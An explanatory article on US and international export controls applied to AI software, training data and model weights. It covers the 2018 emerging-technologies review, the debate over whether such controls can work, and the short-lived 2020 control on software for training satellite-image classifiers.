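# Export controls on AI development tools, training data and trained models

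## How export controls work and what an AI system is built from

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get government permission, usually a licence, before sending certain goods, software or information abroad. They apply mostly to weapons and to dual-use items, civilian products that also have military uses. The main American rules for dual-use items are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces.

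The best-known export controls on artificial intelligence restrict the advanced chips that developers use to train and run models. Chips are physical objects, so inspectors can find and count them. Only a handful of firms make the most advanced ones, which leaves governments few sellers to supervise.

Chips, software tools, training data and trained models are all enablers, or inputs that make AI capability possible. The last three can cross a border as files, without a physical shipment for customs officers to inspect. Since 2018, the United States and China have tried or proposed to control each of these three, despite objections that date back to the first American proposal.

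### What can cross a border at each stage

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which studies arms and the arms trade, divides building a model into four stages: setting its goals, preparing data, choosing a learning method and training. The first stage produces little more than design notes and contracts, though these documents can settle a legal question later.

A learning algorithm is a procedure by which a computer finds patterns in examples, so that nobody has to program each rule. Researchers publish most of the basic ones. Developers usually take an algorithm from a software library, a collection of ready-made code such as PyTorch, instead of writing it themselves. Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, likened these libraries to a "machinist shop", a place for making specialised tools rather than a tool in itself.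 Flynn noted that the companies that build the libraries give them away because they gain free work from outside developers, buyers for related products and recruits who already know the software. Algorithms cross borders as source code or research papers, which anyone can usually download.

The next component is data. Raw text, pictures or sensor readings are of limited use until someone cleans and arranges them. For many systems, people also label the data, for instance by drawing a box round every lorry in a photograph. Large language models are a partial exception, since they learn mostly from unlabelled text. A data set can go abroad as a download or on a drive, or users abroad can log in to a database that stays in the country. If a company hires labellers overseas, the data leaves the country before training starts.

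Training runs the algorithm over the data on large numbers of chips. The model makes a prediction, the software measures the error and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, and the cycle repeats an enormous number of times. Developers measure the work involved as training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, often written FLOP. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* cites the international report's estimate that the largest runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025. A developer can use chips in another country by sending its code and data to a rented data centre there and downloading the trained model.

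That result is a set of model weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the model does. SIPRI describes them as "essentially the 'knowledge' of the model". The weights are stored in files, and anyone with those files and enough chips can run the model or train it further without the developer's help and without paying for the original training. Developers let anyone download the weights of open-weight models but keep those of closed-weight models private.

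Most people use AI models through hosted access, which means the developer or a cloud company runs the model on its own computers and customers reach it through an app or a programming interface (API). When a customer is in another country, questions and answers cross the border but the weights stay where they are. A competitor may still use the answers as training data for another model, a practice known as distillation.

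### Control lists and the Wassenaar Arrangement

Most export controls are based on a list of technical descriptions. If an item matches one, exporters need a licence to send it to certain destinations.

Many countries copy their control lists from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that has met since 1996 to coordinate controls on conventional arms and dual-use items. It has 42 participating states, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). They include Russia but not China. Every year the group updates its Munitions List, which has 22 categories of items designed for military use, and its list of dual-use goods and technologies. In *General Debate Statement*, Molnár (2026), the head of the group's secretariat, called the lists "a public good" that any country may use, whether or not it belongs to the group.

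The group issues no licences. Each government writes the lists into its own law, which takes time. The European Union updated its dual-use list in September 2026 to reflect decisions that Wassenaar and two other groupings had taken in 2025, as The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported. Britain made similar changes through the regulations described in the UK government's *NTE 2025/13 the Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025). The shared lists contain little that is specific to AI. The changes that the Wassenaar chair singled out for 2025 concerned lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, with no mention of AI models or training data.

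The American control list for dual-use items is the Commerce Control List. It has ten categories, numbered 0 to 9, each with five groups, lettered A to E: equipment, test and production equipment, materials, software, and technology. Category 4 is computers, so entries beginning 4D cover software for computers and those beginning 4E cover technology for them. Weapons mostly fall under separate State Department rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations.

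The EAR cover much more than the items on the list. They apply to nearly everything in the United States, to American products anywhere in the world, and to some foreign products that contain American parts or depend on American technology. Items that are covered but not listed are labelled EAR99. Most EAR99 items need no licence for most destinations, but BIS can require one, and several American controls on AI have relied on that power.

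### Goods, software and technology

Export law divides items into commodities, software and technology. BIS's *Definitions of Terms* defines a commodity, or good, as any article, material or supply that is neither software nor technology. Software is a collection of one or more programs. Technology, which has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech, is the information necessary to develop, produce, use, install, maintain or repair an item. It may be recorded in a blueprint or a computer file, or shared in conversation.

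Chips are goods and code libraries are software, but training data and weights are harder to classify. A weights file is a long series of numbers that does nothing until a program loads it, so it is an awkward fit as software. It may fit better as technology. The Wassenaar definition of technical data includes "models" and "formulae", though it lists them alongside blueprints, diagrams and manuals. SIPRI concludes only that the definition could "conceivably" cover algorithms, training data and trained models, and that authorities may treat any of them as software or as technology.

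Information that does not meet the definition of technology falls outside the EAR, so a government that wants to control a data set must first explain what item the data is necessary for. How a file is classified also affects who may look at it inside the United States, because the rule on foreign employees covers technology and source code but not object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine runs.

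### The "required" and "specially designed" tests

A list entry for a missile or a machine tool usually also covers some related software and technology. Two legal tests limit this coverage, which would otherwise extend to every textbook and spreadsheet the engineers used.

Technology is controlled only if it is "required" for the listed item, meaning that it is "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function that put the item on the list. BIS gives the example of an imaginary product X, which needs a licence if it runs at 400 MHz or more. With production technologies A, B and C, a manufacturer can reach only 399 MHz. Adding D and E takes the product past 400 MHz. Only D and E are "required", so A, B and C are not controlled, even though nobody could build the controlled version without them.

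The usual test for software is whether it was "specially designed" for a listed item. The American version has two steps. The first is broad and covers anything with properties peculiarly responsible for the listed performance, as well as any software for use in or with a listed item. The second excludes much of what the first covers. For example, it excludes software that its developers made for general purposes, with no particular product or type of product in mind. The developers must be able to prove this with documents from the time of development, such as design papers, marketing plans or contracts.

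BIS's example is a garage door opener. It sends a coded signal that makes another device act, as does the listed equipment that sets off explosive charges. Someone could wire the opener to a charge, but its short range and simple coding are not what a detonator needs, so it is not specially designed for that use. The test depends on what the developer built into the product, even if a buyer could adapt it for something else. SIPRI points out that states interpret these terms more or less strictly, so the result may differ outside the United States.

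### A model that recognises tanks

Suppose a company trains a model to find tanks in drone footage, for a customer whose targeting system is on the munitions list. The company starts with a published image-recognition algorithm and an open-source library, both of which would work equally well for finding tumours or ripe tomatoes. Like technologies A, B and C, they are necessary but not peculiarly responsible for any military capability. SIPRI expects basic algorithms not to meet the "required" test in most cases, even when the finished model does.

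The company then gathers photographs. Pictures of assorted vehicles matter little on their own, but its staff mark every tank, record the type, and add pictures taken at night, through smoke and from the angle at which a drone would approach. Each step makes the data set more suited to the weapon and less suited to other uses. Training on this data produces weights that contain the ability the targeting system lacked. D and E apply here, and a government may control the labelled data as technology required for the targeting system and the trained model as software specially designed for it. (The Wassenaar Munitions List has separate entries for software and technology, ML21 and ML22.) In 2020, Flynn thought the munitions list already covered the specific data that turns a general algorithm into a militarily relevant system.

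That is probably right for data this specialised. It is much less clear for a model that recognises a thousand kinds of object, including tanks, and that the company sells off the shelf to farmers, insurers and armies. The developers could show that they built it for general purposes, but an army could still use it. SIPRI accepts that controls cannot cover every widely applicable model or data set without seriously disrupting commerce and AI development. It also notes that many arms makers collect and label their own data or commission it for one project, which helps regulators by leaving evidence of what the data was for.

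### Controls on uses, users and people

Governments can also control the export of unlisted items based on their purpose and buyer. An end-use control, also known as a catch-all, requires a licence for an unlisted item if it is intended for uses such as nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. The general-purpose model in the example would need a licence if it were intended for one of these uses.

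Other controls depend on who the buyer is. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* describes BIS guidance on advanced chips. Under that guidance, selling them to a company requires a licence if the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, even if the buyer's office is somewhere else.

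Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the end use and the end user, according to BIS (2024) guidance to industry on diversion. When a licence is required, officials may weigh each application on its merits, or they may start from a presumption of denial, meaning they expect to refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise.

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an is-informed letter. The letter specifies which exports or activities now need a licence, how to apply and how officials will review applications. Ignoring it carries the same penalties as breaking a published rule. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) explained that such letters can cover items that previously needed no licence and can come before any public rule. Chip companies received some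 in 2022 before BIS published its October rule on exports to China. The letters let BIS act quickly, but nobody else knows the terms until the recipient or the government discloses them.

Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export, called a deemed export, to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A conversation or a look at a screen can count as a release if it reveals the technology. The University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* notes that the rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States or certain people with protected status. In an AI laboratory with staff from many countries, any control on technology therefore also governs which employees may see it.

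Downloads, emails and remote logins are intangible transfers, and they count as exports just as shipments do. To allow for cloud storage, the EAR do not treat sending unclassified software or technology abroad as an export if strong end-to-end encryption protects it throughout and nobody deliberately stores it in an arms-embargoed country. Knowingly handing over the password requires the same permission as handing over the file if doing so would release the file to someone who needs a licence. Officials rarely see these transfers. Enforcement depends on investigations and on audits that use digital forensics, according to SIPRI, and some researchers may not realise that they are exporters.

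These definitions fit hosted access poorly. A customer abroad who uploads a drone picture and gets back the word "tank" has used the model without receiving the program or the weights. Unless the answer itself contains controlled technology, it is hard to identify an item that has crossed the border.

### The publication exclusion

Unclassified software and technology fall outside the EAR once someone has made them available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Releasing them through an open library, at a conference or on a public website counts. Sending a manuscript, data set or algorithm to a journal's reviewers also counts if the author intends it to become public on acceptance. A related exclusion covers the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish, but it no longer applies if they or their employer decide to keep the results proprietary.

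BIS has made exceptions to keep control of some published encryption software, a holdover from disputes in the 1990s, and of files posted online that a machine can use directly to make a gun. Neither exception mentions AI. BIS can regulate an image model's weights while a company keeps them on its own servers, but the EAR stop applying to them if the company posts them on a public website for anyone to copy and share.

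## The 2018 US proposal to control artificial intelligence, and the case for and against

In August 2018 Congress told the executive branch to look for technologies that mattered to national security but were not yet on any control list. The instruction is in section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act, now the legal basis for the EAR. Congress called these "emerging and foundational technologies" but defined neither term. China was the main concern. In *Unfinished Business*, a report for the commission that advises Congress on China, Rafaelof (2021) linked the law to Chinese efforts to acquire sensitive American technology and to Beijing's policy of using civilian innovation for military purposes.

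Under section 1758, now part of the U.S. Code, the President leads a permanent process in which the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments identify technologies "essential to the national security of the United States". They draw on classified as well as public information, and the public gets a chance to comment. The departments have to take three factors into account:

- foreign availability, meaning how far other countries have developed the technology themselves
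- the effect that a control may have on the technology's development in the United States
- how well a control would limit the technology's spread to other countries

The Act gives these factors no order or weight, so officials could find that a technology is widely available abroad and control it anyway. Once they identify a technology, the Commerce Department must control it. At a minimum, it must require a licence for exports to countries under an American embargo. Arms embargoes count, so this includes China. The State Department must also propose that the relevant international group, such as Wassenaar, control the technology. If the group has not done so after three years, the American government may decide whether to continue alone.

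Congress also allowed "interim controls", such as is-informed letters. The Commerce Department cited this power in its June 2026 order to the AI company Anthropic, according to the Harvard Law Review.

Identifying a technology also affects investment. The technology becomes a "critical technology" for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which screens foreign purchases of American businesses, and some investors must then notify the committee of their deals.

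### The November 2018 notice

The Bureau of Industry and Security began with an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which an agency uses to ask for comments before it drafts a rule. The notice, *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), listed 14 broad categories, including biotechnology, quantum computing, robotics and hypersonic flight. Under artificial intelligence and machine learning, it gave eleven examples: neural networks and deep learning, evolutionary and genetic computation, reinforcement learning, computer vision, expert systems, speech and audio processing, natural language processing, planning, audio and video manipulation such as deepfakes, AI cloud technologies, and AI chipsets.

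The eleven examples mix methods (neural networks and reinforcement learning), tasks that can be tackled by several methods (computer vision and language processing), and hardware (chipsets). A translation service on a rented server could fall under four of them at once. The list did not include training data or model weights as such, although a control on computer vision technology might have covered both.

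The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to find only specific technologies within these categories that it could control effectively without damaging American leadership in science and industry. It asked seven questions, starting with how to define an emerging technology, and said it did not want to extend its rules to fundamental research. BIS first gave the public a month to reply, then extended the deadline to 10 January 2019.

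### What companies and researchers answered

BIS received 246 responses. *Federal AI Panel Report May Help Guide New Export Controls*, a lawyer's commentary on the process (Abdelhady, 2020), reports that many commenters thought the categories were too broad.

Some objected that much of the technology on the list had existed for a long time. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2019) noted that expert systems, which apply rules written by people, had been in use for almost 40 years and that natural language processing went back to the 1950s. The Internet Association's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2019), a comment on behalf of Google, Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft and other internet companies, argued that controls could not contain technologies that were already global.

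The association also warned that a licence requirement often works as a ban, because small companies lack the staff to apply and decisions about hiring or research may not be able to wait for an answer. It asked BIS to exempt transfers within a company, including deemed exports to foreign employees. Little on the AI list would have met the association's own definition of an emerging technology, which covered only what was "required" to develop an item that gave the United States a specific military advantage, and excluded anything available abroad.

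Other comments concerned the effect on American business. The Center for Data Innovation (2018) expected that most uses of AI would be civilian and that foreign firms would pick up the sales American firms lost. The R Street Institute's *Comments to U.S. Department of Commerce* treated the popularity of American software libraries, such as Google's TensorFlow, as a national advantage that controls could damage. Intel thought controlling a technology before it was fully developed could slow its development. SIA (2019), the chip industry's trade association, wanted BIS to name the military or intelligence application behind each unilateral control and explain why the control would work.

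Most of these commenters had a commercial interest in the outcome. Matheny (2019), in *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, wrote instead as director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Matheny feared that democracies would lose their lead in AI, but advised against controls on AI software because it was easy to steal and hard to define in law, and because it was impractical to list all the algorithms, weights and data sets involved. Since the term "AI" is so vague, Matheny expected careful researchers to share too little and unscrupulous ones to exploit the ambiguity. Matheny did support controls on products designed for police and intelligence agencies, and on sales to users who would build censorship or mass surveillance systems.

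### What came of the notice

BIS never issued a set of controls that matched the AI list. In January 2020 it placed a temporary control on one narrow type of software, used to train programs that classify satellite images. In June 2020 it added controls on 24 items related to chemical and biological weapons, most of which had little to do with the 14 categories. Congress had already begun to lose patience. Abdelhady quotes an October 2019 letter from Representative Michael McCaul, who complained that "China is sprinting ahead" while the regulatory process moved slowly.

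In August 2020 the Commerce Department followed with a notice on foundational technologies, in which it suggested no particular technologies and asked the public how to define the term. In June 2021 Rafaelof concluded that the department had "failed to carry out its responsibilities". Rafaelof also pointed to a consequence of the delay that the companies had not mentioned. Foreign investors had put just over $17 billion into American AI start-ups in 2019 and 2020, and clear definitions would probably have required some of them to notify the investment committee.

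BIS answered three months later. Pelter (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Jeremy Pelter*, testimony by the bureau's acting head, said that critics had misunderstood the task. BIS had never planned a separate list of emerging technologies, because each one would go on the existing Commerce Control List. Four rules had already added 37 of them. (That total includes the January 2020 software control, which BIS had not described as a product of the Act when it issued the rule, according to Rafaelof.)

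Pelter gave several reasons for the slow pace. The agencies that understood new research best often did not deal with exports. Nobody could say which lines of research would succeed, so it was hard to describe what to control. In many fields the United States was only one of several leading countries, and China was close behind.

In May 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped classifying technologies as either "emerging" or "foundational". Its *Commerce Control List* (2022), a proposed rule on four marine toxins, explained that doing so had sometimes delayed controls. The toxins were hardly emerging, since they occur in nature, but new methods of making them arguably were.

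*AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025), a law journal note that applies the Act's factors to AI, says that agencies imposed few software controls because most would not have worked. Pelter's testimony partly supports this, since BIS did worry about foreign availability. The testimony also suggests a simpler reason, that officials found the definitions very hard to write.

### The argument for controlling more than chips

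Since October 2022 the United States has put significant resources into restricting China's access to advanced chips, as Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, describe. Those restrictions strengthened the case for controlling the other enablers as well. The argument has four premises:

1. AI capability depends on several inputs, including chips, software tools, data and trained models.
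2. A rival that cannot get enough chips leans harder on the other inputs.
3. A government can withhold those other inputs.
4. Withholding them costs the rival more than it costs the country that imposes the control.

In a 2020 paper for CSET that developed Matheny's comment, Flynn opposed controls on general-purpose software, untrained algorithms and most data sets. Flynn accepted controls on application-specific software, trained algorithms and militarily sensitive data, but thought existing rules already covered them.

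Flynn accepted that AI needs several inputs. But a necessary input gives a government leverage only if its rival has trouble getting it, and many of the published algorithms were decades old.

The evidence is mixed on whether a rival without chips will turn to other inputs. In Flynn's example, China responded by investing more in chips. When American controls stopped Intel from supplying processors for the Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer, China substituted a locally designed chip. The machine became the fastest in the world and held that title for two years, and the Chinese chip industry gained hundreds of millions of dollars in business that Intel lost.

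By 2024, however, Chinese developers were also acting in line with the premise. A commentary that year from CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, described an industry counting on open-source AI to build efficient models without the barred American chips. A rival can do both, but open-source software is the input a government would find hardest to withhold.

### Which inputs a government can withhold

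Flynn argued against controlling general-purpose software largely because of its owners' incentives. Software piracy is common even when companies fight it, and the companies that own AI libraries want as many people as possible to copy the software. Flynn also argued that a control would mostly hamper Americans, who develop and share this software online. Flynn compared this to American researchers having to mail encyclopedias to one another while everyone else had Wikipedia.

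Sellers of specialised products have different incentives. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, charged many thousands of dollars per user for its software, so it had its own reasons to prevent copying. An export control on such a product requires the seller to add to the precautions it already takes against copying.

This reasoning still holds, but Flynn assumed that general-purpose software would be free and that companies would guard specialised software. Today's leading closed-weight models are general-purpose, and their developers guard them. In an early case mentioned in Flynn's paper, OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, withheld a trained language model in 2019 because of possible misuse, though it released the software and much of the data. Many AI researchers objected.

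The third premise is therefore false for open libraries and published algorithms. It is more plausible for closed model weights and for data that a company or army keeps private, as long as the owner can prevent theft.

### Who bears the cost

Flynn expected broad controls to hurt the United States in several ways. Lost sales would leave companies with less money for research, and start-ups would struggle most with the paperwork. Restrictions on sharing work could drive away foreign researchers. More than half of Silicon Valley's technology workers were immigrants, and the deemed export rule could require licences for some of them. Flynn also worried about relations between the government and AI companies, which were already strained after Google withdrew from Project Maven, a military AI programme.

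Pelter cited figures on commercial satellites, which the United States began to treat as munitions in 1999 while other countries kept them under looser dual-use rules. The American share of global satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63 per cent in 1996–1998 to 41 per cent in 2002–2005. A BIS study put the resulting loss of foreign sales at an average of $588 million a year from 2003 to 2006. One company, calling itself "the supplier of last choice", told BIS that customers in allied countries did all they could to avoid the American rules.

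The rules clearly drove some customers to other suppliers, though the timing does not prove that they caused the whole decline. Satellites were especially unsuited to a unilateral control, because foreign companies made comparable products and the American rules required licences for every country. If a control on one AI model applied only to China, the developer would lose far fewer customers. Such a control would also do China little harm if a similar model were available elsewhere.

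Controls may also have a strategic drawback. CEPA reports the argument that Chinese companies invest less in their own models when they can use Western open ones. If so, cutting off the supply would remove a dependence that the United States might later want to exploit. Flynn made much the same argument for continuing to sell chips. But an open model gives its supplier very little leverage, because users keep their copies whatever the supplier later decides.

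Flynn's objections are decisive against controls on general-purpose libraries and published algorithms, but much weaker against controls on a closed model that few others can match.

### Existing controls on end uses

Emily Weinstein and Kevin Wolf, in an article for CSET after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4, argued that the government could address many of the dangers under existing rules. The catch-all controls, which date from the early 1990s, apply if an exporter has "knowledge" of a forbidden weapons use. An exporter who is aware that such a use is highly probable counts as having knowledge, and so does one who deliberately avoids learning the facts.

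BIS can also require a licence when the exporter is unaware of any risk. Weinstein and Wolf give the example of a foreign company that plans to pass an American AI model to another buyer. If BIS sees a risk that the buyer will use the model to develop a missile, it can tell the company that the transfer needs a licence, and BIS would probably refuse to grant one.

Related rules cover the activities of "U.S. persons", a term that includes citizens, permanent residents and companies. An American who uses an AI model to help develop a biological weapon abroad breaks these rules even if the model is foreign or free to download. The publication exclusion does not protect that person, because the rules regulate the person's conduct, not the software. In October 2022 BIS used this power to restrict American support for advanced chip production in China. Two months later Congress extended it to cover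 support for foreign military, security and intelligence services. Weinstein and Wolf suggested using the new authority where officials could not write a workable technical threshold for AI systems.

They acknowledged several gaps. The controls do not apply if the exporter has no knowledge of a weapons use and BIS has not warned it of one. The controls also do not cover foreigners abroad who use foreign technology, or activity wholly inside the United States that involves no foreigners.

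End-use controls also do not address much of the argument for wider controls, because they restrict particular harmful uses, while that argument concerns a rival's overall capability. A Chinese company could use an American model to speed up its ordinary software development, and so strengthen China's AI industry, without breaking any of these rules.

In a joint proposal, Microsoft and OpenAI favoured controls on users and uses over controls based on performance, since the same facial recognition system can find a missing child or a dissident (Microsoft, 2020). But they conceded that exporters often struggle to learn who is using a product and why. To address this, they proposed building checks into the technology, such as identity verification and hardware that must authorise code before it runs. Such checks are easiest to apply with hosted access, where the company can see each request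 and close an account. Someone who has downloaded the code or weights can try to remove the checks.

### What has changed since Flynn's paper

Flynn wrote that each application built with AI libraries could "only serve a single, narrow purpose". That was a reasonable description of most systems in early 2020, but a large language model can now translate a contract, write a program and answer questions about chemistry. Flynn relied on the "specially designed" test to bring trained models under existing controls. That test excludes general-purpose software, so the most capable models fall outside those controls, which Flynn did not foresee.

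Flynn also assumed that training data came mostly from enormous collections labelled by people. Nine months later, Microsoft's proposal described GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, as trained on "a broad range of internet data". A government cannot easily withhold text that a rival can gather from public websites. Flynn's assumption still fits specialised military systems, such as the tank recogniser, whose developers need labelled pictures that are not online.

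The paper's advice on chips is also out of date. Flynn thought chips were "not yet a promising target" and wanted controls on chip-making equipment first, so that China could not replace American chips with its own. The United States has since restricted both. CEPA says that the chip controls are backfiring, and Cremean considers their benefits limited. But China's need to find other routes to AI capability was largely hypothetical when Flynn wrote, and it is now a practical problem for American policy.

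### Five tests of a controllable item

The Act's three factors do not cover two practical problems: how to describe an item and how to detect its export. Adding these to the points in dispute since 2018 gives five tests for any proposed control. Chip-making equipment, which both Matheny and Flynn recommended controlling, is a useful comparison because it does well on all five.

1. Regulators can define the item. An exporter should be able to tell whether a product is covered, and the definition should not take in large numbers of harmless products. "Computer vision" is too broad to pass, while software built for one listed weapon may be specific enough.
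2. Few parties hold it. According to Flynn, a single firm made the photolithography machines needed to print the most advanced chips. Anyone with an internet connection can have a copy of TensorFlow.
3. The holders can keep it from others. They need good security and a reason to use it. Published code fails at once, whereas the result for closed model weights depends on how well the developer protects them.
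4. Substitutes are poor. If buyers can get something nearly as good from another country, the control mainly hurts the exporter, as it did with satellites.
5. Authorities can detect transfers. Flynn put the price of a photolithography machine at $116 million and production at a few dozen a year, so a missing one would attract attention. Someone who copies a file leaves the original where it was, and the owner may never notice.

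## The 2020 US control on software for training satellite-image classifiers

On 6 January 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a licence to export certain software for training satellite-image classifiers to any country except Canada. It did so through an interim final rule, *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), which took effect immediately and was open to public comment only afterwards, until 6 March. The law firm Akin Gump, in *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control on a Type of Machine Learning* (2020), described this as the first dual-use control explicitly for a kind of AI software.

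Officials considered each licence application on its merits, and only exports by or to American government agencies were exempt from the licence requirement. Companies also needed a licence to show the source code to most foreign employees in the United States. Akin Gump pointed out that this applied even to an employee who had written the code. Flicker, Dayanim and Hutchison (2020) noted in *New Export Regulations on AI Software Could Signal Narrow Approach* that foreign investors seeking control of a company that made the software now faced a mandatory security review.

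BIS did not describe the threat it had in mind. It gave only the general legal standard, that the software might provide "a significant military or intelligence advantage" or that foreign policy might justify a control. SPIE, a society for optics and photonics, guessed in *Export Control on Artificial Intelligence Software May Have Unintended Consequences* that the concern was military intelligence from satellites.

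### The definition, clause by clause

The rule covered geospatial imagery software "specially designed" to train a deep convolutional neural network to analyse such imagery and point clouds automatically. Geospatial images are pictures tied to a place on the Earth, such as satellite photographs. A point cloud is a set of points with coordinates, such as a laser scan of a hillside. A convolutional network passes small filters over a picture to detect edges and textures, then combines these over many layers into shapes and whole objects.

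The software also had to have four features:

1. It has a graphical interface in which the user picks out objects, such as vehicles or houses, to collect positive and negative samples. To build a lorry detector, the user might draw boxes round lorries (positive samples) and round sheds that look like lorries from above (negative samples).
2. It reduces variation among the positive samples by normalising their scale, colour and rotation. The lorries end up about the same size, in similar colours and pointing the same way, so the network has fewer irrelevant differences to learn.
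3. It trains a deep convolutional neural network on the positive and negative samples.
4. It uses the trained network to find the object in other images, by matching the "rotational pattern" of the samples with that of objects in the image. BIS did not define this phrase. It probably refers to recognising a lorry whichever way it faces, which matters in pictures taken from above.

Software with only three of the features needed no licence under this rule.

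Software with all four features would let an analyst build a detector without writing code. If a foreign army fielded a new missile launcher, the analyst could mark some examples, train the network and search thousands of images for more. The rule did not cover exports of the marked samples or the trained network on their own, because they had neither the interface nor the training function.

Several of the rule's terms were unclear. Akin Gump listed possible readings of "geospatial" that ranged from satellite pictures to laser scans made by self-driving cars and phone videos with location data. Read literally, "geospatial imagery and point clouds" leaves out software that handles only pictures, but Akin Gump's summary of the rule replaced "and" with "or". SPIE worried that the references to rotation might cover some published network designs that are built to allow for rotation.

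Lawyers also differed on how much the words "specially designed" narrowed the rule. Cooley's *Commerce Zooms in on AI Software for Geospatial Imagery Analysis* (2020) warned that the phrase can cover software that is only capable of use with such networks. Flicker and colleagues expected it to exclude software that could do the job but was not designed for it. Both can be right, because the first step of the test is broad and the second narrows it. An exporter in doubt could ask the Bureau of Industry and Security for an official classification, but the bureau's *FY 2022 Annual Report* gives an average response time of 141 days.

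### Four products

A labelling tool with no training function falls outside the definition, even if it has the interface and normalises the samples. A foreign customer can load the labelled images into a free training program and get much the same detector. The EAR forbid deliberate evasion, so a company could not safely split a controlled package into two downloads. But customers can combine tools from different makers.

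PyTorch can train a convolutional network on satellite images, but it does not meet two of the definition's requirements. Its developers made it for general purposes, and it has no interface for picking out samples. Anyone can download it, so it is also outside the EAR. The rule was consistent with Flynn's distinction between general and application-specific software.

The rule described a complete commercial package for satellite analysts. A seller needed a licence to export a package with all four features to Britain as well as to China. But a small change in design could take the package outside the rule. Instead of turning every lorry to face the same way, a developer can train the network on many copies of each lorry, turned to different angles. This common method, called data augmentation, also produces a network that recognises lorries in any position, but it adds variation to the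 samples, whereas the definition requires software that reduces it. Akin Gump also noted that the rule did not cover services, so a company could probably keep the package on its American servers and let foreign customers use it there.

Users of a present-day vision model may not need to train it, because its developer has already trained it on a huge and varied collection of pictures. To find lorries, the user types "lorry" or points to an example. Such a model has no function for training a network on the user's samples, and its developer did not design it specially for satellite images. Many of these models are transformers, the design behind large language models, rather than convolutional networks. A specialised detector may still do better on radar images or rare equipment, but where the general model is good enough, a foreign analyst can find lorries without any of the software that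 the rule described.

### A temporary classification

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed the 2020 control through its 0Y521 series rather than the procedure for emerging technologies that Congress had created in 2018. BIS had set up the series in *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2012) for sensitive items that matched no entry on the Commerce Control List. The Y is a placeholder for the item's group, so software becomes 0D521, and the 5 marks a control that only the United States applies. In 2013, for example, BIS added to the series source code for fly-by-wire systems, which control aircraft electronically, according to the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2012 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2013).

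The classification lasts one year. BIS may extend it twice, for a year each time, but only if the US government has asked the relevant international group to adopt the control. After three years, the control can continue only if the head of BIS decides that it is needed for national security or foreign policy. Otherwise the item is reclassified as EAR99. Exporters cannot appeal the classification, but they can send BIS comments.

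According to Akin Gump, officials usually discover such items when a company asks for a ruling on a new product that no existing entry covers. That could explain why the definition reads like a description of one software package. Some in the industry suspected this. Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce's Export Control on AI Software Causing Confusion, Industry Says* (2020) quoted Barbara Ryan, an adviser to the World Geospatial Industry Council, as asking, "Who do they want to target?" BIS declined to comment.

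Ken Montgomery of the Computing Technology Industry Association said in the same article that companies, universities and governments around the world could build this type of software. SPIE reported evidence that countries outside Wassenaar might already have gone beyond what the rule described. If so, the control gave foreign customers a reason to buy elsewhere and did little to limit what they could do.

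### The attempt to get other countries to agree

The United States sent its proposal to the Wassenaar Arrangement within the first year. The group did not meet in 2020 because of the pandemic, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the control in *Technical Amendments to the Export Administration Regulations* (2021). BIS extended it again a year later, in *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), because limited deliberations in 2021 had left too little time for the proposal. By then BIS was calling the software an "emerging technology" and citing the 2018 Act's provisions on such technologies. Neither extension changed the definition, and the terms that companies had asked about in early 2020 remained undefined.

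The pandemic does not fully explain the delay. In December 2021 the Wassenaar governments did agree on several new controls, including one on software for designing an advanced type of transistor, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Regulations Updated to Reflect Multilateral Regime Changes*.

The Wassenaar Arrangement apparently never adopted the control. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) records that the group held its first plenary since 2019 from 30 November to 1 December 2022. Russia, a member, had invaded Ukraine that February. Wassenaar decides by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. SIPRI found that the invasion significantly affected the work of all four export control groups, which made only a few changes to their lists. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Dual-Use Export Controls Updated* lists the US entries that BIS later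 revised to reflect Wassenaar's December 2022 decisions. These cover items such as lasers, gravity meters, submersibles and gas turbine engines, and none is specific to satellite-image software.

The American control was due to end on 6 January 2023, five weeks after the plenary. To extend it again, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have had to publish a notice and change the date in its table of 0Y521 items, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*. The table still gives the 2023 date and lists no amendment after January 2022. CustomsMobile's copy of the supplement, checked in June 2026, has the same text. The control therefore almost certainly lapsed after three years, leaving the software classified as EAR99.

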